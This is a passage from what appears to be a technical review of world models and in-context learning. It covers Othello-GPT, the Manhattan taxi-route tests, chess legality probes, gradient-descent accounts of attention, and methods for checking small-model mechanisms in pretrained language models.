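Among the three methods that let the model attend across documents, those with burstier sequences also have better in-context learning at both lengths, as expected from the Omniglot results. IntraDoc doesn't fit this pattern, since its coefficient is practically the same as UniChunk's but its accuracy is more than five points higher.

Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that related documents may help because they distract the model less, not because of burstiness itself. They also measured attention across two unrelated documents placed one after the other. At 256 tokens into the second document, models trained with joined documents still put about half of their attention on the first.

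Burstiness could still explain part of IntraDoc's gain. IntraDoc's coefficient is so close to UniChunk's that it probably describes the whole sequence, including documents the model could not attend to. A single document is likely to be burstier than a sequence of several, so the text available for each prediction may have been burstier under IntraDoc than the coefficient suggests.

In the Omniglot experiments, changes that strengthened in-context learning usually weakened memory for trained items, but BM25Chunk and IntraDoc did better than MixChunk on both in-context learning and factual questions. The in-context tests differ, however. Several of the classification tasks ask whether a review is positive or negative, so a model can use what it already knows about these words, whereas the Omniglot test assigns labels at random so that only the context can help.

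## Othello and street-map models trained on different kinds of sequences

A board game has the same rules whether people play it or a program picks legal moves at random. Researchers can therefore train one model on human games and another on random games, and check both against the true board. But human and random games differ in many ways at once, whereas the Omniglot experiments changed one statistic at a time.

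These comparisons are about world models, which are internal representations of the states and rules behind a model's training sequences. A model trained on Othello games receives only a list of squares, not the board. Training rewards correct predictions however the model arrives at them, so the model might track the discs or rely on patterns that work only in familiar games.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves does not show directly.

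In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on two sets of games. The "championship" set has about 140,000 human games from two online archives, of which they held back a fifth for testing. The "synthetic" set has 20 million training games made of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc is one token.

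The championship model's most probable move was illegal in 5.17% of positions in unseen championship games. The synthetic model's error rate on unseen synthetic games was 0.01%, and an untrained network's was 93%. Memorisation cannot explain the synthetic model's low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another model without any of the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate on the usual test games was still 0.02%.

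They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, probes with one hidden layer were wrong for 1.7% of squares in the synthetic model and 9.4% in the championship model, compared with about 25% in an untrained network. Linear probes, which are simpler, had error rates above 20% in both trained models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later brought the error of linear probes below 10%, with probes that predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black or white.

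To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked the model's top predictions against the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model does use this representation to choose moves.

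The same kind of edit shows which squares matter for a prediction. In the synthetic model, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense for a model that learned to predict good moves. The clearest evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board internally therefore comes from the model trained on random games.

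### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still encode nothing about the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and n rows until it is full. A column is a legal choice as long as it has fewer than n discs, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

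If a model ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7, any move it picks is legal in about 99.3% of states. With 1,000 rows, a column can have 1,001 different heights, and only one of them is full, so the share of states in which all seven columns are open is (1,000/1,001)⁷.

Telling two states apart may require looking several moves ahead. Suppose two boards are identical except that the third column has room for three more discs on one and five on the other. The same next moves are legal on both boards, but four consecutive drops into the third column are legal only on the board with room for five.

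### The compression and distinction tests

Vafa and colleagues describe the world as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives either one next state or a rejection for each state and action. The valid continuations of a sequence therefore depend only on the current state, not on how the sequence reached it.

A language model gives every continuation a nonzero probability, so the tests need a cut-off. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 0.01.

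The compression test checks whether two histories that reach the same state allow the same continuations:

1. Choose a state and two different histories that lead to it.
2. Sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history.
3. Check whether the model also accepts all 30 after the second history. A single rejection gives the pair a score of 0, and otherwise it scores 1.

The distinction test checks whether different states allow different continuations:

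1. Choose two different states and a history that leads to each.
2. List the shortest continuations that are valid from the first state but not from the second. Call this list B.
3. Count how many continuations in B the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.

Distinction recall is this count divided by the size of B. Distinction precision is the share of continuations that separate the true states, among those that separate the two histories in the model's predictions.

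The Connect-4 model that ignores the game accepts every continuation after every history, so it has a distinction recall of 0 but a perfect compression score. A high compression score is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the underlying state unless its distinction scores are also high.

The compression test is also strict. If each of the 30 continuations had 25 tokens, the model would have to pass 750 checks per pair. A model with an independent 0.1% chance of failing each check would pass all of them only 47% of the time.

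### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models that give directions in Manhattan. They started from taxi trips recorded in early 2014 and matched each pickup and dropoff point to the nearest of 4,580 intersections. A training sequence lists the origin, the destination and then the turns, each as one of eight compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million possible states.

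The taxi records contain only the endpoints of each trip, so Vafa and colleagues computed the routes. For the shortest-paths set, they found the shortest route between each pair of endpoints. For the noisy set, they made 50 versions of the map with randomly lengthened streets to imitate traffic, then found the shortest routes in each version. They generated the random walks without using the taxi trips. A program picked a starting intersection, took random streets for up to 100 steps, and recorded its stopping point as the destination.

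So none of the three sets contains a route that a driver is known to have taken, and the first two are at most semi-synthetic. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still calls them "real-world Manhattan taxi trajectories".

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
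| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

In the last row, there is a 10% chance at each step that a random legal turn replaces the model's choice. The model then has to find its way from wherever that turn leads.

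Even rare detours often made the shortest-paths model fail. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, 34% of routes failed. The model's training routes average about 38 turns, so this rate would put at least one detour into roughly a third of them. This suggests that a single such detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

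Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Whenever a model made an impossible turn, their program added a street that would make the turn possible. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets running in the wrong direction and crossing over others. When they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the model made them, the map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

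The random-walk model had the highest compression score at cut-offs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001, so its advantage on the compression test does not depend on the exact cut-off. It also had the highest distinction recall except at the lowest cut-off, where its recall fell to 0.11 because the model accepted nearly everything.

The distinction test is a less fair measure of the other two models. A model that represented every street correctly and always took the shortest route would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. The test would count that turn as rejected, so the model would get a low recall even though its map was correct. The compression test does not have this problem, because an ideal shortest-route model would give the same directions after any two histories that led to the same state.

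The choice of histories may also favour the random-walk model. Vafa and colleagues generated the histories as random walks ending at the chosen state, so they resemble that model's training data. They report using only histories in which the model gave every token a probability above the cut-off, which should remove the most unusual histories but not the whole difference. The detour results do not depend on these histories, although detours also give a shortest-route model sequences unlike its training data.

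### The same tests on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two models of Li and colleagues, and here one training set does consist of recorded human behaviour.

| | Championship games | Synthetic games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games without detours | 100% | 100% |
| Valid games with 1% random detours | 66% | 99% |
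| Valid games with 10% random detours | 5% | 97% |

The gap in compression is much larger than in Manhattan, while the gaps in distinction recall and in performance after 10% detours are about the same size. However, the test positions for compression and distinction come from simulated random games, which again resemble the synthetic model's training data.

The compression score of zero may also arise partly because the history of a human game contains information that the board does not, such as how well each player has played so far. A good predictor of human moves should use this information, so it might reasonably predict different continuations from the same board. This seems unlikely to explain the score fully, and it cannot explain why the championship model makes illegal moves after a detour.

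### Inside the street-map model

A model might fail these tests because its map is inaccurate or because it uses an accurate map poorly. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model to find out which.

Averaging the activations from rides through an intersection, then subtracting the average over all intersections, gives a direction in activation space for that intersection. The direction closest to the current activations indicates which intersection the model represents as the taxi's location. At layer 18 of 48, this method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections. Probes also predicted which intersection a turn leads to, with 89% accuracy at intersections not used to fit them.

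To test whether the model uses this map, Beckmann and colleagues subtracted the direction for the taxi's current intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that leads to the goal from the new intersection. It never made that turn without the edit, and made it in 8% of cases when the edit used the directions of random intersections.

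The model therefore has a good map, and its mistakes come mainly from losing track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a small space, with 244 dimensions containing 90% of the variance. Many of these directions overlap, so the signal for one intersection also partly activates others. The correct signal is usually the strongest, but when it weakens, the other signals can lead the model to choose a turn that is legal at another intersection but not at the taxi's real position.

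The signal weakened most on long rides that were still far from their goal. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal made up 0.1% of states in normal rides, but 5.4% in a test with randomly chosen endpoints. Random walks also leave some situations almost unexplored, even though they cover the streets well.

The compression test measures how well a model tracks its position during the continuation, as well as whether it identifies that two histories lead to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146, the activations showed the correct intersection after both histories. When the researchers moved the goal further away without changing the histories, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, although the model still identified the shared intersection almost every time.

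They also added the direction representing the correct intersection to the activations after every move. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Better tracking therefore prevents some of the failures, but not all of them.

Models trained on shortest routes look quite different inside. They seem to learn which way to go without learning much about where they are. The method was at least 90% accurate for only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-paths model and 17.1% in the noisy one. Both models still had a usable "goal compass", a representation of the direction to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues set this compass to a chosen direction, the resulting routes were off by 26° and 23°, not much worse than the random-walk model's 18°.

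These low figures are hard to reconcile with those of Vafa and colleagues, whose probes identified the current intersection with over 90% accuracy in both models. One possible reason is that Vafa and colleagues scored all positions together, which gives busy intersections more weight, while Beckmann and colleagues scored each intersection separately. The two studies also used different kinds of probe.

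Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. They report that *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a 2025 follow-up by Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan, found a similar grouping and was critical of it. A model that groups states this way might be learning only what it needs for the next move. In the random-walk model, however, the grouping coexists with an accurate map. It also makes some errors harmless, because the model can confuse two such intersections and still choose a legal turn.

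### Coverage or quantity

Random sequences might produce better world models because they reach unusual states, or because researchers can generate so many of them. The original Othello comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because its synthetic set had nearly 180 times as many training games as its championship set.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello experiment with seven types of language model and several amounts of data. They tested each model on the kind of games it was trained on, and asked it to predict either one move or two in a row. The table gives the percentage of illegal predictions for a GPT-2 model trained from scratch.

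| Training games | Championship, one move | Synthetic, one move | Championship, two moves | Synthetic, two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 78.5 | 76.3 |
| 20,000 | 17.7 | 26.8 | 34.7 | 70.8 |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6 | – | 43.6 |
| 2 million | – | 10.4 | – | 29.0 |
| Full set | 5.6 | under 0.1 | 28.1 | 5.2 |

When each was trained on 20,000 games, the championship model made fewer errors than the synthetic model. This held for all seven types of model, with or without earlier training on language. Training on 2 million synthetic games still gave a higher error rate than training on the full championship set of about 133,000. The synthetic model's advantage in making legal moves therefore depends on far more data.

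This does not show that models learn the rules better from championship games. Human games are probably more predictable than random ones, so a model can often choose a legal move by choosing a common one. Yuan and Søgaard also measured only legality, so their results do not show whether the championship model would still fail after detours if it were trained on 20 million games.

Data quantity is a weaker explanation for the Manhattan results. The noisy set has 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-paths set, and its model has 17 times as many parameters, but the noisy model did no better than the shortest-paths model on compression or detours and only slightly better on distinction recall. Vafa and colleagues also trained the noisy model on its data five times and the random-walk model only once. The noisy model therefore processed more tokens in total, about 8.4 billion compared with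 4.7 billion, although it saw fewer different sequences.

Model size does not explain the difference either. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a smaller random-walk model with 48 narrow layers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) gives 88 million parameters for a transformer of these dimensions, almost the same as the shortest-paths model. In the smaller random-walk model, the method for reading positions was at least 90% accurate for 99.7% of intersections. Its layers are arranged differently from those of the shortest-paths model, and it was still trained on random walks, so this comparison controls for size but not for the amount of data.

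Coverage fits the Manhattan results better. The noisy routes all stay close to some shortest route, so adding more of them gives the model little experience of being off course, whereas random walks often include detours. The training data does not have to include every possible sequence, as the Othello model trained without one of the four opening moves shows. However, the other openings can lead to some of the same boards as the omitted one.

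Random walks also change what the model has to learn. The direction of the destination is a strong clue to the next turn on a shortest route but a much weaker one on a random walk, where the model has to know the current intersection to tell which turns are possible. The Manhattan experiment changed both coverage and how much tracking position helps prediction, so the result might come partly from the second change and not from coverage alone.

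The exact scores also depend on how a model is trained and for how long. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trained random-walk models for six passes through the data because performance generally had not settled after one. Vafa and colleagues trained their model for only one pass, so more training might have improved its scores. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* improved compression by training models to predict several future tokens instead of one.

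### Chess and a matched comparison

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) offers the closest thing to a matched comparison, using chess. Balogh and Jelasity trained models with the same 86-million-parameter design for three passes over either 500,000 random games or 500,000 high-quality games. They then had each model play black against opponents that made only legal moves, and counted the games in which the model made an illegal move. Their strongest opponent chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

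When the models sampled from their four most probable moves, this opponent broke both models in 99.8% of games. An opponent that moved at random broke the model trained on random games in 96% of games and the one trained on high-quality games in 95%. With equal amounts of data, random games gave no clear advantage, but the test could hardly have detected one because both scores were so close to 100%.

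More training data helped with both kinds of game. When the models always played their most probable move, the random opponent made a model trained on 10 million random games fail 67% of the time, and one trained on 16 million human games only 11% of the time. In Othello, by contrast, models trained on random games did better. However, each game in this test began with ten moves from the model's own training data.

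Balogh and Jelasity then started the human-game model from random openings. After 60 random moves, the random opponent got the model to make an illegal move in 50% of games, and the strongest opponent did so in 86%, up from under 40%. They conclude that the model had seemed reliable because its play tended to return to familiar positions. It may also have checkmated weak opponents early, leaving fewer chances for an illegal move.

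Balogh and Jelasity's probe results suggest another similarity with the street maps. One of their opponents tried to make the probe misread the board as badly as possible. Most of the illegal moves the model made against it were illegal even on the board that the probe reported. Information about the board was available in the activations, but the model did not use it reliably. Unlike Li and colleagues in Othello, Balogh and Jelasity found little causal connection between the probed board and the chosen move.

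A matched experiment would train the same architecture on equal numbers of human and random games, with the same number of passes over the data, and repeat this at several dataset sizes to separate the effect of quantity from that of coverage. It would test every model on the same positions, drawn from both kinds of game. It would also need measures that do not penalize a model for avoiding legal but bad moves, such as compression tests, detour tests and edits to the board representation.

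Researchers could also add random moves to human games in varying proportions, keeping the total number of games fixed. If a few random moves greatly improved a model's ability to recover from detours, coverage would be the better explanation. For Manhattan, a test on real data would also need the routes drivers took, because the taxi records give only the endpoints.

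## Checking small-model findings in pretrained language models

In the Othello and street-map studies, researchers could train several models on different data and compare them. Few groups can afford to do this with large language models, so many first find a mechanism in a small model trained on a synthetic task, then look for it in a language model pretrained on a large body of general text.

Similar behaviour alone is weak evidence that a large model uses the same mechanism as a small one. The weights and activations could provide stronger evidence, but they are much harder to interpret in a large model.

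### Gradient descent in one attention layer

One bold claim of this kind is that transformers learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, calculates how the loss changes with each weight and then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. According to this claim, the language model's own weights stay fixed while it reads the prompt, and its activations update a much smaller, temporary model.

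The simplest temporary model is a line through the origin, y = wx. For N examples, the mean of half the squared errors is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

and one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the weight by

Δw = −(η/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.4. The errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying each by its input gives −2 and −8, which average −5, so the weight rises by 0.4 × 5 = 2. For a new input of 3, the updated model predicts 6.

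An attention layer can get the same answer without ever computing w. When the starting weight is 0, the prediction for a new input x′ is

Δw · x′ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx′).

Linear attention can compute this sum. It gives each example a score by multiplying its input by the new input, then adds up the outputs, each weighted by its score. Here the scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.2 gives 6.

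Standard attention first applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Scores of 3 and 6 would become about 5% and 95%, and the weighted sum would be 3.9. The exact equivalence therefore holds for linear attention, which most language models do not use.

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives weights that make one linear attention layer carry out a step of gradient descent for inputs and outputs of any dimension. A stack of such layers can take several steps.

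However, a single gradient descent step from zero weights just adds up the known outputs, giving more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that statisticians have long used similar methods, called kernel smoothing. A model that matches one step could equally be described as computing a weighted sum. Matching several steps is more distinctive, because each step corrects the errors left by the last.

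### What the regression models learned

These weights exist, but training might never find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained one layer of linear attention on sequences of ten examples, each with a ten-number input x and an output y = w·x. They drew a new w for every sequence, so the layer could not succeed by memorising tasks. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, with the step size that worked best across 10,000 tasks.

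The trained layer and the gradient step made nearly the same predictions and responded almost identically to small changes in the new input. Their errors also increased equally when the inputs were larger than in training. After a correction for scale, averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the loss unchanged, which would be surprising if the two sets of weights worked differently.

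The gradient descent account fits deeper models less well. Models with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A modified algorithm that also transforms the inputs at each step matched them closely. For five layers, however, it needed ten adjustable numbers, and averaging the weights no longer preserved the loss. Models with softmax attention matched gradient descent less well than those with linear attention.

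These experiments put x and y into a single token, whereas a prompt usually gives a question and then its answer. When von Oswald and colleagues put x and y in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to combine each pair in its first layer and take one step of gradient descent in its second. They suggest that induction heads could be a special case of gradient descent, because an induction head also starts by copying information between neighbouring tokens.

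Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. But their hypothesis was about transformers trained on next-item prediction in general, including language models.

### The claim in pretrained models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the regression experiments show what transformers can do, but not what they learn from ordinary text. The regression models were trained only on lists of examples followed by a query and were tested in the same format, which seldom appears in the text that language models train on.

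Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B. At LLaMA's size, over 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would be zero, but LLaMA's own matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This difference is weak evidence against the claim, because a model could do the same computation in rotated coordinates, where few entries would be zero. Von Oswald and colleagues also note that only certain products of the matrices have to match their construction.

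Another objection is that the constructed weights include a division by the number of examples, so they would have to change whenever that number changed. The regression models mostly avoided this problem because the number of examples was fixed. Softmax attention might also do something like this division, since the shares of attention it assigns always add up to 1.

The order of the examples poses a more serious problem. Gradient descent averages over all the examples before it takes a step, so swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) doesn't change its prediction of 6. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders. Reordering them changed its output probabilities more than it changed those of copies fine-tuned on the same examples, even when the fine-tuning method was sensitive to order. This counts against an exact equivalence, but it doesn't rule out that the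 model does something close to gradient descent that gives recent examples more weight.

Shen and colleagues then compared the model's ten most probable tokens after in-context learning with those after fine-tuning. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. In-context learning was also more accurate in most settings. Fine-tuning on eight news items gave an accuracy of 42%, and 512 items raised it only to 69%. The examples in a prompt may therefore help the model recognise a task it already knows, instead of teaching it a new one.

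For this comparison, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, with 200 passes over the examples. Von Oswald and colleagues propose that a prompt works like a few training steps on a small temporary model, and nobody knows which of LLaMA's weights, if any, would correspond to that model. The comparison is therefore better evidence against the idea that a prompt works like fine-tuning the language model itself than against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal.

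Dai and colleagues proposed that stronger idea in 2023, after finding that prompt examples and fine-tuning changed a language model's attention outputs in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison and added an untrained model, which cannot learn in context, as a baseline. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Across five datasets, the average was 0.09 for both the pretrained and the untrained model. But for changes in the attention scores, the average was higher for the pretrained model, at 0.22 compared with 0.15.

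Deutch and colleagues also found a flaw in the original measure. It rescaled the vectors before subtracting them, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

Fine-tuning also adjusts each layer using gradients from later layers, which aren't available when a model reads a prompt because each layer then receives information only from earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues designed a form of fine-tuning that respects this restriction, and it raised the average similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 across six datasets. The similarity is still low, but the increase suggests that a more limited version of the claim might fit the evidence better. These results do not contradict von Oswald and colleagues' findings on one-layer models, which satisfy the restriction automatically.

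Later work has made the synthetic models more realistic. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) extend the account from linear to softmax attention and from regression to classification. In their task, each class has a random centre on a sphere, and a point belongs to the class with the nearest centre. They show that one softmax layer can take a gradient step that gives the most weight to examples near the new point and uses a smaller step size when many examples are nearby. They report that trained layers use this solution. However, the models have only one layer and learn only from lists of labelled points, so Shen and colleagues' objection about training data still applies.

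*Context Collapse* (2026) presents gradient descent as one of several theoretical accounts of in-context learning. Another account is that the model averages over the hypotheses that fit the context. Even in regression, the algorithm may depend on the model's size. Shen and colleagues report that Akyürek and colleagues found small models behaved like gradient descent, while larger ones came closer to an exact least-squares solution.

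*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) provides indirect evidence from recent language models. Its experiments used gradient descent to update a model's weights as it processed a document. This reduced the loss by 5–20% in models with softmax attention, but by less than 1% in hybrid models that include linear attention. The paper argues that the hybrids' internal state already serves the same function as these updates. That would fit the exact equivalence between linear attention and a gradient step, and it suggests that softmax attention alone does not provide all the benefits of gradient descent. But a difference in loss is not enough to identify the algorithm inside either kind of model, so gradient descent remains an open hypothesis about language models, even though it explains small regression models well.

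### Hierarchical data and a real training run

Models trained on synthetic data that shares more of the structure of language might develop mechanisms closer to those of language models. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, claim that the mechanisms match for three phenomena.

Rohweder and colleagues generated a corpus with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with others, each with a fixed probability. A document expands into sections, then paragraphs, then sentences with subjects, verbs and objects. The words are meaningless symbols with Zipfian frequencies. In a second, flat corpus, each token depends only on a fixed number of tokens just before it. The researchers trained identical 17-million-parameter transformers on the two corpora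 and compared them with saved versions of OLMo-1B from different stages of its training on natural text.

Induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, appeared abruptly in the grammar model after about 6,000 training steps. They developed similarly in OLMo-1B, although they levelled off slightly earlier in the grammar model. The model trained on flat data never developed them.

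Rohweder and colleagues say these heads can match sequences of up to ten tokens, but their test cannot show this because it repeats a random sequence in full. A head that matches only the current token would usually find the right position too. The results for one to ten tokens were identical.

Function vectors are activations that carry a task from one prompt to another. If a prompt pairs several countries with their capitals, copying certain activations from it into a prompt that contains only "Peru" should make "Lima" more likely. In the grammar model, this effect also increased sharply after about 6,000 steps. Rohweder and colleagues' chart of this effect omits OLMo-1B, so we can't use it to check whether the timing matches.

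The Hydra effect is a form of self-repair in which later layers compensate when a researcher ablates an earlier one. Rohweder and colleagues set one layer's output to zero, measured how much the score of the correct token dropped at the next layer, and counted a larger drop as a stronger Hydra effect. This is odd because successful compensation should make the drop smaller, and a large drop may only mean that the next layer depends on the ablated one. On this measure, the effect began in the deeper layers and later settled in the middle ones in both the grammar model and OLMo-1B. It was stronger in the grammar model and absent in the model trained on flat data.

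The clearest match is therefore in when and how induction heads develop. This match is a similarity between two curves, and the study doesn't compare the circuits that produce them.

It is also unclear whether hierarchy is the cause. In the flat corpus, the recent tokens contain everything needed to predict the next one, and the rules never change, so a model gains nothing by looking further back. That alone could explain why no induction heads formed. Chan and colleagues obtained in-context learning from sequences without hierarchy, and Reddy obtained induction heads, because the same items recurred within a sequence. The two corpora also have different word frequencies, with a Zipf exponent of 1 in the grammar and exponents centred on 2 in the flat data. A better control would be flat data with recurring items and the same word frequencies as the grammar. Rohweder and colleagues claim that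 hierarchy is sufficient for these phenomena, not that it is necessary.

Rohweder and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why hierarchy should lead to self-repair. If several passages give evidence about the same hidden variable, such as the topic of a document, several components can each infer it, and the others remain when a researcher removes one. They assume that training tends to spread information across components instead of concentrating it in one, which they acknowledge is unproven for transformers in general.

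### Simplified explanations that fail on new data

To look for a mechanism in another model, a researcher first needs a description of the mechanism, usually a simplified one. A common way to simplify is to keep only the few directions in which the activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether simplified models still behave like the original on unfamiliar data.

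Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of correctly nested brackets from a Dyck language, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The trained models seemed to do this by working out the nesting depth in the first layer and using it to direct attention in the second.

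Friedman and colleagues then reduced the vectors that control attention in the second layer to as few as four dimensions. On new sequences with familiar nesting patterns, the simplified models made the same predictions as the originals nearly every time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original models remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified ones often made different predictions.

Another simplification gave all the attention to the bracket with the highest score. It was a good substitute for the original model except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. On those, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Depending on the simplification, a researcher could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well a model generalises.

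The problem also occurred with naturalistic data. Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. This drop in agreement was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords. For one head that behaved like an induction head, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

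The general warning from the synthetic data also applied to natural data, but deeper nesting, which caused problems in the artificial bracket languages, caused no noticeable problem in Java. Friedman and colleagues suggest that human-written code contains other clues to the right bracket, so the prediction depends less on any one attention head.

This may be partly because the researchers chose the simplifications using training data. A direction that varies little in familiar sequences looks unimportant, even if the model needs it for unfamiliar ones. Including more varied data could help, but a weakly represented feature might still be lost. The same problem could affect a search for a synthetic-task mechanism in a language model. If the search fails, the mechanism may be absent, or its description may lack a part that matters only on natural text.

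### Models with known circuits

Researchers also need to test whether their tools can find a known circuit. They cannot do this on an ordinary language model, because nobody knows its true circuits. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 small transformers whose circuits they knew in advance.

The program Tracr can turn a simple algorithm directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, unlike those of trained models. Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow the same algorithms internally. They ran a model on two inputs, replaced one component's activations on the first input with those from the second, and trained the model to change its answer exactly as the algorithm would. They also swapped activations in components outside the intended circuit, but there they penalised any change in the answer. The resulting weights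 looked much more like those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's did.

Gupta and colleagues then tested several automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models. One method, ACDC, intervenes on the model to decide which connections belong to a circuit. It clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison had found little difference between the two, but it relied partly on circuits that people had identified by hand, which may have contained mistakes.

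These models are very small, and each performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. They also contain too few features to test SAEs meaningfully. One model implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers used sentence templates to find in a language model, but the others implement short algorithms.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on such simple models will not work on large ones. This may not hold for methods that rely on gradients. The gradients in these models were unusually small, possibly because training continued until every intervention gave the right result, so these methods could do badly here for a reason that does not apply to ordinary language models.

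### When a mechanism should generalise

Before claiming that two models share a mechanism, researchers have to decide what would count as the same one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of different models can correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
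- **Position:** they occupy similar layers, in absolute terms or relative to the model's depth.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they have a similar geometry in the weights or activations.

A claim can hold in one of these ways but not in another. For example, the induction heads in Musat and colleagues' networks had the same function but not always the same position. Rohweder and colleagues' evidence on induction heads concerns function and development. Von Oswald and colleagues compared weights, but only between a trained regression model and their own construction.

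Trott also suggests that the mechanisms most likely to recur across models are those that help predict the next token and are useful building blocks for more abstract behaviour. Their function should also involve the tokens a model processes, rather than a category that people have imposed on the model. Induction heads are a good candidate by these standards.

To test the approach, Trott measured attention to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, using nine random seeds for each size. Heads specialised in this kind of attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all the models, though somewhat earlier in larger ones. The heads' positions varied more than their timing, especially between models of different sizes. Trott acknowledges that attention patterns alone do not establish what a head does, so these results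 are stronger evidence about how the heads develop than about their function.

All the models in this experiment learned from the same data, so the experiment can't show whether the timing would be similar with a different corpus. Trott cites Zhang and colleagues (2024), who report similar circuit structures in models trained on different languages. If that result holds more widely, the relations between components may carry over from one corpus to another more reliably than the components' exact positions.

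## The same circuit on template prompts and on ordinary text

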